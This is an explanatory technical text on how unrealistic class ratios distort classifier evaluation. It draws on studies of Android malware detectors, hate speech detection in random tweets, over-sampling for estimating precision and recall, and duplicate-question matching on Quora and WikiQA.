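To find a good share, Pendlebury and colleagues search for the one that gives the best F1, precision or recall on held-out data without exceeding a limit on errors. With one year of training data, the procedure works as follows:

1. Train on the first eight months and keep the last four for validation, with 10% malware in the validation data.
2. Train a detector at the natural share of about 10% and record its average monthly score on the validation data.
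3. Remove goodware from the training data until malware makes up a larger share, and retrain. Keep the apps that the detector finds hardest to classify, since they say most about where the boundary should go.
4. Accept the new share if the validation score beats the best so far and the error is within the limit.
5. Repeat in steps of, for example, five percentage points, then train on the whole year at the best share found.

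The limit applies to a different error for each goal. When the goal is recall, at most 5% of goodware may trigger a false alarm. When the goal is precision, the detector may miss at most 15% of malware. For F1, the detector may misclassify at most 10% of all apps. That limit is not very strict, because calling every app harmless would misclassify about 10%.

The procedure sets the malware share of the training data without using the test set, as it should. Its benefits vary considerably. In the 2018 experiments, raising that share to 50% improved MaMaDroid's average monthly F1 from 0.32 to 0.53. MaMaDroid missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, so it made more errors in total.

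Kan and colleagues applied the procedure to Drebin and to DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table shows their results for the four test years. F1, precision and recall are averages of monthly scores. The false positive rates are estimates from the published counts, which imply about 181,000 harmless apps in the test set.

| Detector and goal | Malware share in training | False alarms | Missed malware | False positive rate | F1 | Precision | Recall |
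|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no tuning | 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 1.8% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Drebin, F1 | 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 6.7% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Drebin, precision | 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 1.4% | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Drebin, recall | 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| DeepDrebin, no tuning | 10% | 4,711 | 13,180 | 2.6% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| DeepDrebin, F1 | 20% | 6,381 | 11,509 | 3.5% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
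| DeepDrebin, precision | 5% | 2,069 | 16,961 | 1.1% | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| DeepDrebin, recall | 95% | 86,487 | 1,844 | 48% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Drebin gained far more from keeping up with new malware than from tuning its training ratio. Tuning the ratio for F1 raised its F1 by just 0.01 and almost quadrupled its false alarms. Retraining it every month on all the new apps raised its F1 to 0.79, and labelling only 1% of new apps each month for retraining raised it to 0.63.

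The versions tuned for recall were supposed to flag at most 5% of goodware, but Drebin flagged about 27% and DeepDrebin about 48%. The procedure checks this limit only on the four validation months, so later years can exceed it. The 2018 version of the procedure also never let malware exceed half of the training set. Kan and colleagues dropped this cap because they thought the error limit made it unnecessary, which probably increased the false alarms. For 2015 and 2016, Drebin tuned for recall raised 3,728 false alarms with the cap (a false positive rate of around 6%) and 13,978 without it (more than 20%).

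Training on 95% malware also means discarding most of the data. The training year has roughly 58,000 apps, of which about 5,800 are malware, so reaching 95% means keeping only about 300 of the harmless ones.

Kan and colleagues also tried the procedure on Windows programs and PDF files, where they had no good estimate of the real malware share and used the ratio in existing data sets. For Windows programs, raising the malware share of the training set from 25% to 50% increased average F1 from 0.80 to 0.83. For PDF files, raising it from 4% to 10% increased average F1 from 0.97 to 0.98. These results show that tuning can help at the ratios in those data sets, but it is unknown whether users encounter malware at the same ratios.

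### Does the training ratio only move the threshold?

Williams argues that changing the training ratio has the same effect as changing the threshold. If so, a developer doesn't need to discard any apps. Williams extends the argument to support vector machines, which also give each item a graded score. Pendlebury and colleagues disagree. They say that retraining at a different ratio changes the shape of the boundary as well as its position, and so represents the rare class better.

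A recent study of imbalance appears at first to support them. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, started with a balanced genomic data set and removed items of one class to create ratios of up to 100 to 1. For logistic regression and similar models, recall on the rare class fell from 0.75–0.80 to almost zero at 20 to 1. Recall fell more slowly for random forests, which still found a few rare items at 100 to 1.

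Yet their own theory explains most of this collapse by the threshold alone. It assumes two bell curves, as in the example above. If d is the distance between their averages and η the number of common items per rare one, recall on the rare class is

Φ(d/2 − ln(η)/d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With d = 1.5, recall is 77% for balanced classes, 11% at 20 to 1 and 1% at 100 to 1. AUROC is 0.86 in all three cases, and a lower threshold for the rare class would bring its recall back.

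(The taxonomy divides imbalance into normal, mild, extreme and catastrophic regimes, but the boundaries are a poor guide to practice. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué write that in the catastrophic regime every item gets the label of the common class. By their formula, recall is still 50% where that regime begins, at about 3 to 1 for d = 1.5. They also write that the overall error grows with imbalance, whereas in this example it falls from 23% for balanced classes to about 5% at 20 to 1.)

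Williams's argument holds if the model has the right form and enough data to learn how the two classes differ. Real detectors may not meet these conditions. With 400 training items at a ratio of 100 to 1, only about four are from the rare class, too few to learn much from. If the true boundary is curved, the best straight-line approximation can have a different slope depending on which class has more points. A model with more adjustable parameters than training items can fit the whole training set perfectly, including its noise. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that noise from the common class can then dominate what such a model learns about the rare one.

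The search for a training share keeps the goodware that is hardest to classify, so the goodware left in the training set is no longer a random sample. This selection changes more than the ratio, and it can change how even an ideal classifier ranks apps. Both accounts can therefore be right, since Williams describes the effect of the ratio alone, and Pendlebury and colleagues describe retraining on a limited and selected set of apps.

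The published scores make it hard to tell which effect was more important for Drebin. As its false positive rate rises from 1.4% to 1.8%, 6.7% and 27%, its average recall rises from 0.28 to 0.39, 0.54 and 0.75. Moving the threshold of a single detector could produce much the same sequence. A direct test would be to adjust the untuned detector's threshold on the same four validation months and compare the results. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, balancing the training data gave almost the same results as moving the threshold for logistic regression.

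If retraining does help, removing goodware may not be the best method. A developer can instead keep every app and give errors on malware more weight. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compared the two methods on artificial data for models with many parameters. Both could equalise the two classes' error rates, but weighting had much lower error than discarding items. The best weights differed from the class ratio, which is a reason to choose them on validation data.

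### How common are unrealistic ratios?

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. In 10%, the researchers ignored a large class imbalance when interpreting their results.

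The review did not separately count papers with an unrealistic class ratio, so neither figure gives their share. Sampling bias includes taking malware and goodware from different sources as well as using a wrong ratio. The 10% covers mistakes of interpretation, which researchers can make even with a realistic test set. Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of those who replied agreed that such mistakes were frequent in security research, while 46% thought they were easy to avoid.

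If a data set contains too much of the rare class, they suggest using the Matthews correlation over precision and recall. But the Matthews correlation also depends on the class ratio, so correcting precision to the real ratio, or reporting the two error rates separately, would be safer.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to read the list of mistakes before they design an experiment, but practice is mixed. Chow and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the earlier work, keep the 10% share in testing and give their sampling program a setting for changing it. They mention MalNet, a public data set with only about 6% goodware, on which labeling everything as malware would give an F1 of 0.97. They reviewed 42 Android data sets, mainly for other problems, such as dates and app stores. Only two met at least three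 of their five recommendations, and one of those was from the 2018 study.

Chow and colleagues also showed that a test with the right class ratio can still be badly misleading. They trained detectors on balanced sets and tested them on sets with 10% malware, using apps from Google Play and from other stores. One detector, a neural network called HCC, had an F1 of 0.81 when all the apps came from Google Play. When the goodware came from Google Play and the malware from other stores, its F1 rose to 0.94. They then tested this second version on malware from Google Play and goodware from other stores, and its F1 fell to 0.08 because it had mostly learned to tell the stores apart.

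## Hate speech in a random day of Twitter posts

The 10% malware share in the Android tests was a rough average of other people's estimates. A researcher can also measure a base rate directly by labelling a random sample. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Twitter (now X) and found hate speech in about 0.7% of tweets. The detectors tested had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on data sets from earlier research. The researchers concluded that the earlier data sets greatly overestimate real performance. They do overestimate precision, but the lower base rate could explain the whole drop, and the detectors may be no worse at ranking random tweets than at ranking the older test items.

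### Counting hate in 240,000 tweets

Tonneau and colleagues sampled from a dataset of all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The dataset's creators saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter had little time to remove anything. Tonneau and colleagues excluded retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish). They drew another 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

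Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as race or gender, or promotes violence against them. An offensive tweet contains insults or swearing without such a target. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

The hate rate ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. It also depends on how hate speech is defined. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 30,000 random tweets per language from the same day, applied Twitter's own policy, which does not list political groups as protected. The average rate was 0.29%. The German rate was 0.25%, compared with 1.0% in the first study, where 66% of German hate was political.

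Few earlier researchers had sampled at random, because most of the labels would go to harmless tweets. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021), many instead labelled only tweets containing words from a list of "hate words". This finds more hate per label but misses any hate that uses other words. The paper mentions one data set in which 31% of the tweets were hateful and a single user had written 96% of the racist ones.

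### Results on three kinds of test set

For each language or country, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded hate speech models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also tested Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and two small language models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1. They asked each language model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score.

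They ran these detectors on the random tweets, on a sample of the academic data sets, and on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for known difficulties in detecting hate speech. Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the academic data and 87.2% on HateCheck.

Perspective did best on random tweets in most languages. The table gives its average precision for places with a published hate rate, with 95% margins for the random tweets.

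| | Hate rate | Academic data | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 52.9% | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| German | 1.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% (± 4.4) |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% (± 5.9) |
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% (± 5.8) |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 44.1% | 8.6% (± 6.5) |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% (± 6.1) |

Tonneau and colleagues also give the English academic figure as 58.9%. In Nigeria, a model from *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) scored 30.9%, much better than Perspective. It was adapted to Nigerian tweets, and its training labels followed much the same definition of hate as the test labels.

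### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

A detector with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 84% when 30% of posts are hate speech, and 8% when 0.7% are.

Average precision also falls as the base rate drops, although Tonneau and colleagues chose it because they considered it well suited to rare classes. For the two bell curves from the malware example, which are 1.5 standard deviations apart, average precision is about 74% at a base rate of 30%, 48% at 10% and 9% at 0.7%.

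The last figure is close to the 9.4% on random tweets. The same ranking would reach the academic average of 40% at a base rate of only about 7%. Hate is probably more common than that in the academic data, since it made up 31% of the data set that Rahman and colleagues mention and 14% of their own. If so, the difference in base rates accounts for the whole drop, and the detectors rank random tweets better than they rank the academic data.

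Perspective's average precision was 40.1% on the French academic data and 37.7% on random French tweets, of which less than 2% were hateful. Unless hate is almost as rare in the academic data, Perspective must have ranked the random tweets better. The academic data may be harder to rank because keyword searches collect harmless posts that contain the same words as hateful ones (hard negatives). Inconsistent labels could also make them harder, since they combine many data sets with different definitions.

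High scores on HateCheck are probably also due in large part to its base rate. One English model had an average precision of 0.6% on random tweets, barely above the 0.4% expected from random ranking, but it scored 65.9% on HateCheck. A model that poor could get such a score if about two thirds of the test cases were hateful.

The base rate also distorts comparisons between samples. Perspective scored 42.9% for India and 10.1% for English, but hate was about four times as common in the Indian sample. Under the bell-curve model, a ranking that scores 42.9% at India's base rate would score about 22% at the English base rate. The difference in base rates would then explain roughly 60% of the gap.

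### Evidence that the tweets differ too

Tonneau and colleagues attribute much of the low precision to offensive tweets, which share swear words and insults with hateful ones. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful tweets. They made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample.

These offensive tweets are clearly hard negatives, but a high ratio of offensive to hateful tweets does not show that the negatives have changed. Removing 95% of the hateful posts from a data set with 1,000 hateful, 1,000 offensive and 4,000 neutral posts makes offensive posts 20 times as common as hateful ones but leaves the non-hateful posts unchanged. The figure to compare is the share of offensive posts among the non-hateful ones. In a random sample with 0.7% hate and ten offensive tweets for each hateful one, that share is about 7%,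 and many academic data sets may well have a higher share.

The evidence about the hateful tweets is stronger. In eight of the twelve samples, political hate was much more common than the attention it gets in academic research would suggest. In ten samples, it was also overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best detector failed to rank in the top 1%. Changing the base rate cannot make a detector better at recognising one kind of hate than another.

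Tonneau and colleagues also found that detectors did better where the groups targeted in real tweets matched those that academic data sets focus on (a correlation of 0.76 over the twelve samples). But they measured performance by average precision, and India, which had the best score, also had the most hate. Recalculating the correlation with AUROC would remove the influence of how common hate is.

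Overlap between training and test data may be another cause. The academic data combine all the hate speech data sets the researchers could find, probably including some that the public models were trained on. An Indonesian model scored 90.2% on the academic data and 3.5% on random tweets, while Perspective fell from 65.5% to 11.1%. A model trained on many of the academic posts would produce this pattern.

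To separate these causes, researchers could report AUROC on both kinds of data. They could then weight the hateful posts in the academic datasets to make up 0.7% of the total and recalculate average precision. The fall from 40% to the new figure would be the effect of the base rate. Any difference between the new figure and 9.4%, in either direction, would come from the posts and their labels.

The academic data sets could be reweighted a second time so that offensive posts and posts aimed at each targeted group have the same shares as in the random tweets. If this closed the remaining difference, the mix of posts would be enough to explain it. If not, the wording of the posts, the annotators' definitions or overlap with the training data would be more likely causes. The shares can be calculated from the existing labels on the random tweets, but someone would have to label offensive posts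 and their targets in any academic data set that lacks those labels.

### Newer models on rare hate

In the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model much larger than the two in the first study, though no longer the newest. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. Perspective's average precision ranged from 2% for Turkish, which it does not support, to 31% for French.

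At a base rate of 0.29%, a detector that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have a precision of 21%. To reach 50% precision, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 380 of the others.

The instructions to GPT-5.1 may have made the task harder. Their definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", while the annotators followed Twitter's policy, which covers direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the model's false positives could therefore be tweets that count as hate under its instructions but not under the policy. It would be fairer to give the model the annotators' guidelines.

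Other tests of language models have used less representative data. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, of which 329 were hateful. In one run, it caught 229 of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 221 of the others, for a precision of 51%. If only 0.7% of comments were hateful and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 3%. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o correctly classified 97.7% of 133 posts from the social network Bluesky. Only three of the posts were hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would have been just as accurate.

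Low precision does not make the detectors useless. In the follow-up, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a moderator who reads those tweets finds hate about 16 times as often as one who reads at random. With a realistic test set, researchers can also work out how much reading this takes:

share of tweets to review = recall × base rate / precision

Using this formula, Tonneau and colleagues estimated in the first study that catching more than 80% of hate speech would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reviewing 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most places. For Nigeria, Tonneau and colleagues had earlier estimated that moderators would need to check about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to catch 60%.

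### What random sampling costs

At a base rate of 0.7%, a random sample of 20,000 tweets contains about 140 hateful ones. At 0.2% it contains about 40, and the Kenyan sample had only 31. (Tonneau and colleagues also report 430 hateful tweets for India, but 1.7% of 20,000 is 340.)

A true positive rate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 140 positives and almost 9 points with 31. Having few positives also explains the wide margin for Kenya, where Perspective's average precision could be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

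In an average sample, annotators had to label about 143 tweets to find one hateful tweet, which takes 429 labels with three annotators per tweet. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 for three labels on each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents per tweet. At that price, labeling 20,000 tweets would cost about $10,000. Finding each hateful tweet would cost about $74 if 0.7% of tweets are hateful, and $260 if 0.2% are.

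Rahman and colleagues used a cheaper method. They trained five kinds of model on five older data sets and ran them on a large random collection of tweets. They then labelled a random selection of the tweets that at least one model scored above a threshold. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, which lowered the cost to about $4 per hateful tweet. Existing detectors did much worse on this broader range of hate than on their original data.

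But this method cannot measure the base rate or a detector's recall on all tweets. Nobody labels the tweets that every model scored low, so the hate speech among them goes uncounted.

### Labelling more of what the classifier flags

In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) keep some of the savings and can still measure recall. They wanted to monitor classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel or finance, some of which make up less than 1% of all email. Human editors had to label fresh samples regularly, and the company wanted precision and recall estimated to within 5 percentage points.

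Over-sampling the positive class requires a supply of items already known to be positive. Shang and colleagues over-sample the items that the classifier flags, which takes no labels to find. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the classifier on all items and count how many it flags.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged items, taking a larger share of the flagged ones.
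3. Label both samples. Let TP be the number of positives in the flagged sample and FN the number in the unflagged sample.
4. Divide the share of flagged items sampled by the share of unflagged items sampled. The result, s, is the over-sampling ratio.

The estimates are then

precision = TP / number of flagged items labelled

recall = TP / (TP + s × FN)

Precision needs no correction because it is calculated only from flagged items. Unflagged items were sampled at a lower rate, so the formula for recall counts each missed positive s times.

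As an example, take the detector with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and run it on a million tweets, of which 7,000 are hateful. It flags 53,850 tweets, including 4,200 hateful ones, and misses the other 2,800. Researchers who label 5,000 flagged and 15,000 unflagged tweets can expect to find about 390 and 44 hateful ones. Here s is 5.86, so the estimates are

precision = 390 / 5,000 = 7.8%

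recall = 390 / (390 + 5.86 × 44) = 60%

The labelled tweets also let us estimate the base rate. Each flagged tweet in the labelled sample represents 10.8 tweets and each unflagged one represents 63.1, so about 7,000 of the million tweets are hateful.

A simple random sample of 20,000 tweets would give 95% margins of ± 1.6 points for precision and ± 8.1 for recall. The over-sampled design narrows them to ± 0.7 and ± 7.4. The margin for precision shrinks far more because the design includes nearly five times as many flagged tweets. Estimating recall still depends on finding hateful tweets among the unflagged ones, and only about one in 340 of those is hateful.

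### How much to over-sample

Shang and colleagues derive the margins for both estimates. Write p for precision, r for recall and q for the share of unflagged items that are positive. The 95% margins are approximately

precision: 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / number of flagged items labelled]

recall: 1.96 × r(1 − r) × √[(1 − p)/TP + (1 − q)/FN]

More over-sampling always narrows the margin for precision. For recall there is a best ratio, because labels spent on flagged items are no longer available for finding missed positives. Shang and colleagues prove that the margin is smallest when

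flagged items labelled / unflagged items labelled = √{[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]}

They illustrate this with a random sample of 5,000 emails, in which the classifier found 138 positives, missed 108 and raised 22 false alarms, giving a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 56.1%. The table applies their formulas to this classifier, using 5,000 labels in each case.

| Design | Flagged emails labelled | Unflagged emails labelled | Margin for precision | Margin for recall |
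|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 160 | 4,840 | ± 5.3 | ± 6.2 |
| Same numbers, flagged share known | 160 | 4,840 | ± 5.3 | ± 4.8 |
| s = 1.8 (best for recall) | 284 | 4,716 | ± 4.0 | ± 4.8 |
| s = 5 | 709 | 4,291 | ± 2.5 | ± 4.9 |
| s = 10 | 1,242 | 3,758 | ± 1.9 | ± 5.2 |

Almost all of the improvement in recall appears in the second row, before any over-sampling. A simple random sample leaves the share of emails that the classifier flags uncertain, but the company can count it exactly by running the classifier on all email. Over-sampling then mainly improves precision, with little loss in recall even when s is 10.

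Shang and colleagues calculate that 4,605 labels are enough to bring both margins within 5 points for this classifier. A simple random sample would need about 7,700. For a classifier that flags almost a third of all email, 447 labels would be enough, without over-sampling.

They also checked the intervals by simulation, drawing 1,000 samples in each of twelve settings. The 95% intervals from their formulas contained the true precision in 92.7% to 95.8% of samples and the true recall in 93.6% to 96.1%. The formulas rely on a normal approximation, which needs at least five or ten items in every cell of the confusion matrix. When positives are very rare, the sample can easily contain fewer missed positives than that. Sampling more heavily from the unflagged items with the highest scores would find more of them, and weighting would correct for the uneven sampling.

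The flagged sample also works for only one classifier at one threshold, because a different classifier would flag other items, many of them unlabelled. This is no problem for a company monitoring a classifier already in use. A random sample is better for comparing many detectors, as Tonneau and colleagues did, because anyone can test a new detector on the same 20,000 tweets without paying for more labels.

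## Duplicate questions: one match in 190,000 pairs

Annotators had to label about 143 random tweets to find a hateful one. They would have to label about 190,000 random pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora to find one duplicate pair. Researchers who build data sets for this task therefore pick pairs that look alike, which changes the kind of negatives in the data as well as the class ratio.

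In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) tested models that had an F1 of up to 80.2% on the usual kind of test data. Over all pairs, these models had a precision of at most 3.5%, even when they had to find only a fifth of the duplicates. Better-chosen training pairs and a different model together raised that precision to 60%.

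### Why matches are so rare

Quora wants a single page for each distinct question, so it has to compare every new question with all the old ones. A collection of n questions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The Quora test set has 8.5 billion pairs, which implies about 130,000 questions. Only 43,413 of the pairs are duplicates.

The base rate depends on the size of the collection. The average question in the test set has about 0.67 duplicates. If that number stays the same while the collection doubles, the duplicate pairs double but the total number of pairs quadruples, so the base rate halves.

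Mussmann and colleagues also used WikiQA, a data set for finding sentences that answer a question. Pairing every test question with every sentence gives 17 million pairs, of which 293 are correct, or about one in 57,000.

### How the original data sets chose their negatives

Quora released more than 400,000 labelled question pairs in 2017. Its first sampling method produced many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It warned that the questions in the dataset were not representative of the questions people ask on the site.

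Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) built WikiQA from 3,047 questions in Bing's search logs, each paired with a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on. Crowdworkers judged whether each sentence in the page's opening summary answered the question. Yang and colleagues kept the questions that the summary did not answer, nearly two thirds of the total, because a real system has to recognise those too. This made WikiQA more realistic than an earlier data set that had left them out. Still, 5% of the 29,258 sentences were correct answers, and even the incorrect ones came from pages on the right topic.

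Both data sets consist largely of hard negatives. They contain few or no unrelated pairs, although almost all pairs in use are unrelated. The way pairs were selected also left clues to their labels. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) identifies the number of times a question appears in the Quora data as one such clue. Testing on all pairs removes this clue because every question then appears equally often.

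### An F1 of 80% and a precision of 3.5%

Mussmann and colleagues trained four language models of the time (BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on the original training data. Each model read the two texts of a pair together. The table gives the best score on each measure, and these scores sometimes come from different models.

| Test data and measure | Quora | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original kind, F1 | 80.2% | 53.6% |
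| Original kind, mean average precision per question | – | 84.6% |
| All pairs, precision at 20% recall | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| All pairs, average precision | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The 84.6% for WikiQA covers only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect sentence. Leaving out the unanswerable questions roughly doubles the share of positives, and most later papers report results only for the remaining questions.

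A recall of 20% on Quora means finding about 8,700 of the 43,413 duplicates. At a precision of 3.5%, there are about 27.6 false positives for each duplicate found (0.965 / 0.035), or about 239,000 in total. Out of 8.5 billion negatives, that is a false positive rate of 0.0028%, or about 3 in 100,000.

With the same threshold but equal numbers of duplicates and random non-duplicates, precision would be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.000028), or 99.99%. A test with 1,000 pairs of each class would probably produce no false positives.

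The model ranks pairs well. If its scores followed the two bell curves of the malware example, the averages would have to be about 3.2 standard deviations apart to give these rates, and AUROC would be about 0.99. The model would flag fewer than two pairs per question, and one in 29 flagged pairs would be a duplicate.

The original Quora test set is also nearly balanced, with 42% duplicates, but its negatives are much harder. RoBERTa's accuracy of 84.4% and F1 of 80.2% imply that it recognised about 76% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged about 9% of the non-duplicates. At a base rate of one duplicate in 190,000 pairs, these rates give a precision of 0.004%. That is almost certainly far too low for all pairs, because most of them are much easier to reject than Quora's "related questions". Correcting for the class ratio cannot predict the all-pairs score when the negatives are so different.

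One model confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?", a pair few people would mistake for duplicates. The training data did not adequately cover such pairs.

### Counting false positives among 8.5 billion pairs

To calculate precision, Mussmann and colleagues needed to count each model's true and false positives. They could easily count the true positives by running the model on all 43,413 duplicates, but running it on every negative would have taken too much computing time.

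A simple random sample of negatives would not have worked well either. In the paper's example, there are 10 billion negatives and the false positive rate is one in a million, so there are 10,000 false positives. A random sample of a million negatives has a 37% chance of containing no false positives, which would make the estimate zero, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would make the estimate at least double the true number.

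They used importance sampling instead, which samples more heavily where errors are likely and weights the results to compensate:

1. Use BERT, before any training on the task, to turn each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Collect the pairs with the most similar vectors. The Quora test set had 12.8 million of these "nearby" negatives, about 0.15% of all pairs.
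3. Run the classifier on every nearby negative and on a random sample of the rest.
4. Add the two counts, after scaling up the second:

false positives ≈ flagged nearby negatives + (number of other negatives / number sampled) × flagged negatives in the sample

The estimate is correct on average for any classifier, and it varies less if the nearby pairs contain many of the errors. The over-sampling of flagged emails described earlier uses the same principle, but the classifier under test determines that sample. Here a separate model selects the nearby pairs, so the same sample works for every classifier.

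### The labels nobody had collected

Nobody had labelled 8.5 billion pairs, so Mussmann and colleagues inferred most of the labels. On Quora, if question A was a duplicate of B and B was a duplicate of C, they counted A and C as duplicates. This raised the number of duplicates in the whole data set from 149,263 to 228,548. They treated all other pairs as non-duplicates. For WikiQA, they assumed that a sentence answered a question only if the crowdworkers had said so.

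Inferring duplicates through chains can multiply mistakes. One wrong label that links two groups of ten questions creates 100 false duplicate pairs. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports that such chains caused a "catastrophic precision collapse" on its two largest data sets, although its links came from a classifier's predictions instead of human labels.

Mussmann and colleagues checked for the opposite mistake, counting real duplicates as negatives. On the development set, a separate set for tuning, the best standard model had a precision of 8.2% at 20% recall. They read 100 of its apparent false positives, 50 from the nearby pairs and 50 from the random ones. The model was actually wrong on 72% of the nearby pairs they read and 92% of the random ones, so they raised their estimate of its precision to 9.5%.

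This is still too low. Their formula removes the mislabelled pairs from the false positives but does not add them to the true positives, even though the model was right to flag them. If P₀ is the precision before the check and P₁ their corrected figure, the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates is

1 − P₀ × (1 − P₁) / P₁

which gives about 22%. The model is therefore better than reported, but nearly four in five of its alarms are still false.

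The same figures imply that roughly two thirds of the model's apparent false positives were outside the nearby pairs, where the questions' BERT embeddings were close together.

### Letting the model choose which pairs to label

Labelling random pairs would have supplied the missing easy negatives but almost no duplicates, so Mussmann and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which pairs to label next. They needed a model that could search billions of pairs quickly, so they built CosineBERT. It turns each text into a vector separately, then calculates the probability of a match from the two vectors' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

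The procedure for Quora was as follows:

1. Use BERT as it comes to find the 2,048 most similar pairs, and label them.
2. Train CosineBERT on all the pairs labelled so far.
3. For each question, find the 1,000 others with the closest vectors. Pairs outside these lists are almost certainly negative, so the model never has to score them.
4. Among the listed pairs without a label, choose those with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, and label them. Each batch is one and a half times as large as the last.
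5. Train again, and repeat until there are ten batches, or 232,100 labelled pairs.

For WikiQA, they used 100 neighbours and four batches, for a total of 16,640 pairs. They used the inferred labels to simulate annotation instead of paying annotators.

Choosing uncertain pairs tends to balance the classes without any rule about the ratio. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, about half of the pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5 are duplicates. The negatives among them are also hard for the current model, and the selected negatives change as the model improves.

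The table compares versions of CosineBERT trained on different sets, each tested on all pairs. The two training sets with random negatives could not exist in practice, because building them requires having already found all the positives.

| Training pairs | Positives, Quora | Average precision, Quora | Positives, WikiQA | Average precision, WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 of 232,100 | 2.8% | 1 of 16,640 | 1.3% |
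| Original data | 124,625 of 257,421 | 15.4% | 1,040 of 20,360 | 2.2% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 of 232,100 | 25.1% | 169 of 16,640 | 8.2% |
| All positives, random negatives | 124,625 of 249,250 | 22.2% | 1,040 of 16,640 | 9.1% |
| As many positives as in the last row, random negatives | 87,594 of 232,100 | 19.0% | 742 of 16,640 | 8.5% |
| Active learning, most probable matches | 103,181 of 232,100 | 32.4% | 757 of 16,640 | 15.1% |
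| **Active learning, most uncertain pairs** | 87,594 of 232,100 | 32.5% | 742 of 16,640 | 20.1% |

Active learning also needed fewer labels. On the Quora development set, it reached an average precision of 22.6% after 16,640 labels, while choosing the most similar pairs in a single round reached only 21.9% with all 232,100 labels.

At 20% recall, precision on the Quora test set was 60.2%, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 7 in ten million. A manual check on the development set raised the precision estimate for that set from 55.1% to 79.3%, and counting the relabelled pairs as correct would raise it to about 86%. The random sample contained no false positives for this model, but judging by the figures for another version, each one would have represented roughly 1,700 pairs. Up to three could easily have been missing by chance, and including three would lower the 55.1% estimate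 to about 45%.

### Was it the negatives, the model or the balance?

The main Quora result, a rise in average precision from 2.4% to 32.5%, combines the effects of switching to CosineBERT and training on pairs chosen by active learning. CosineBERT already reached 15.4% with the original training data, so active learning only about doubled its average precision. On WikiQA, CosineBERT did no better than the standard models with the original data (2.2%), so nearly all of the gain came from the new training pairs.

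Mussmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT, which reads both questions together, on several of the Quora training sets.

| Quora training data | Ordinary BERT | CosineBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.4% | 15.4% |
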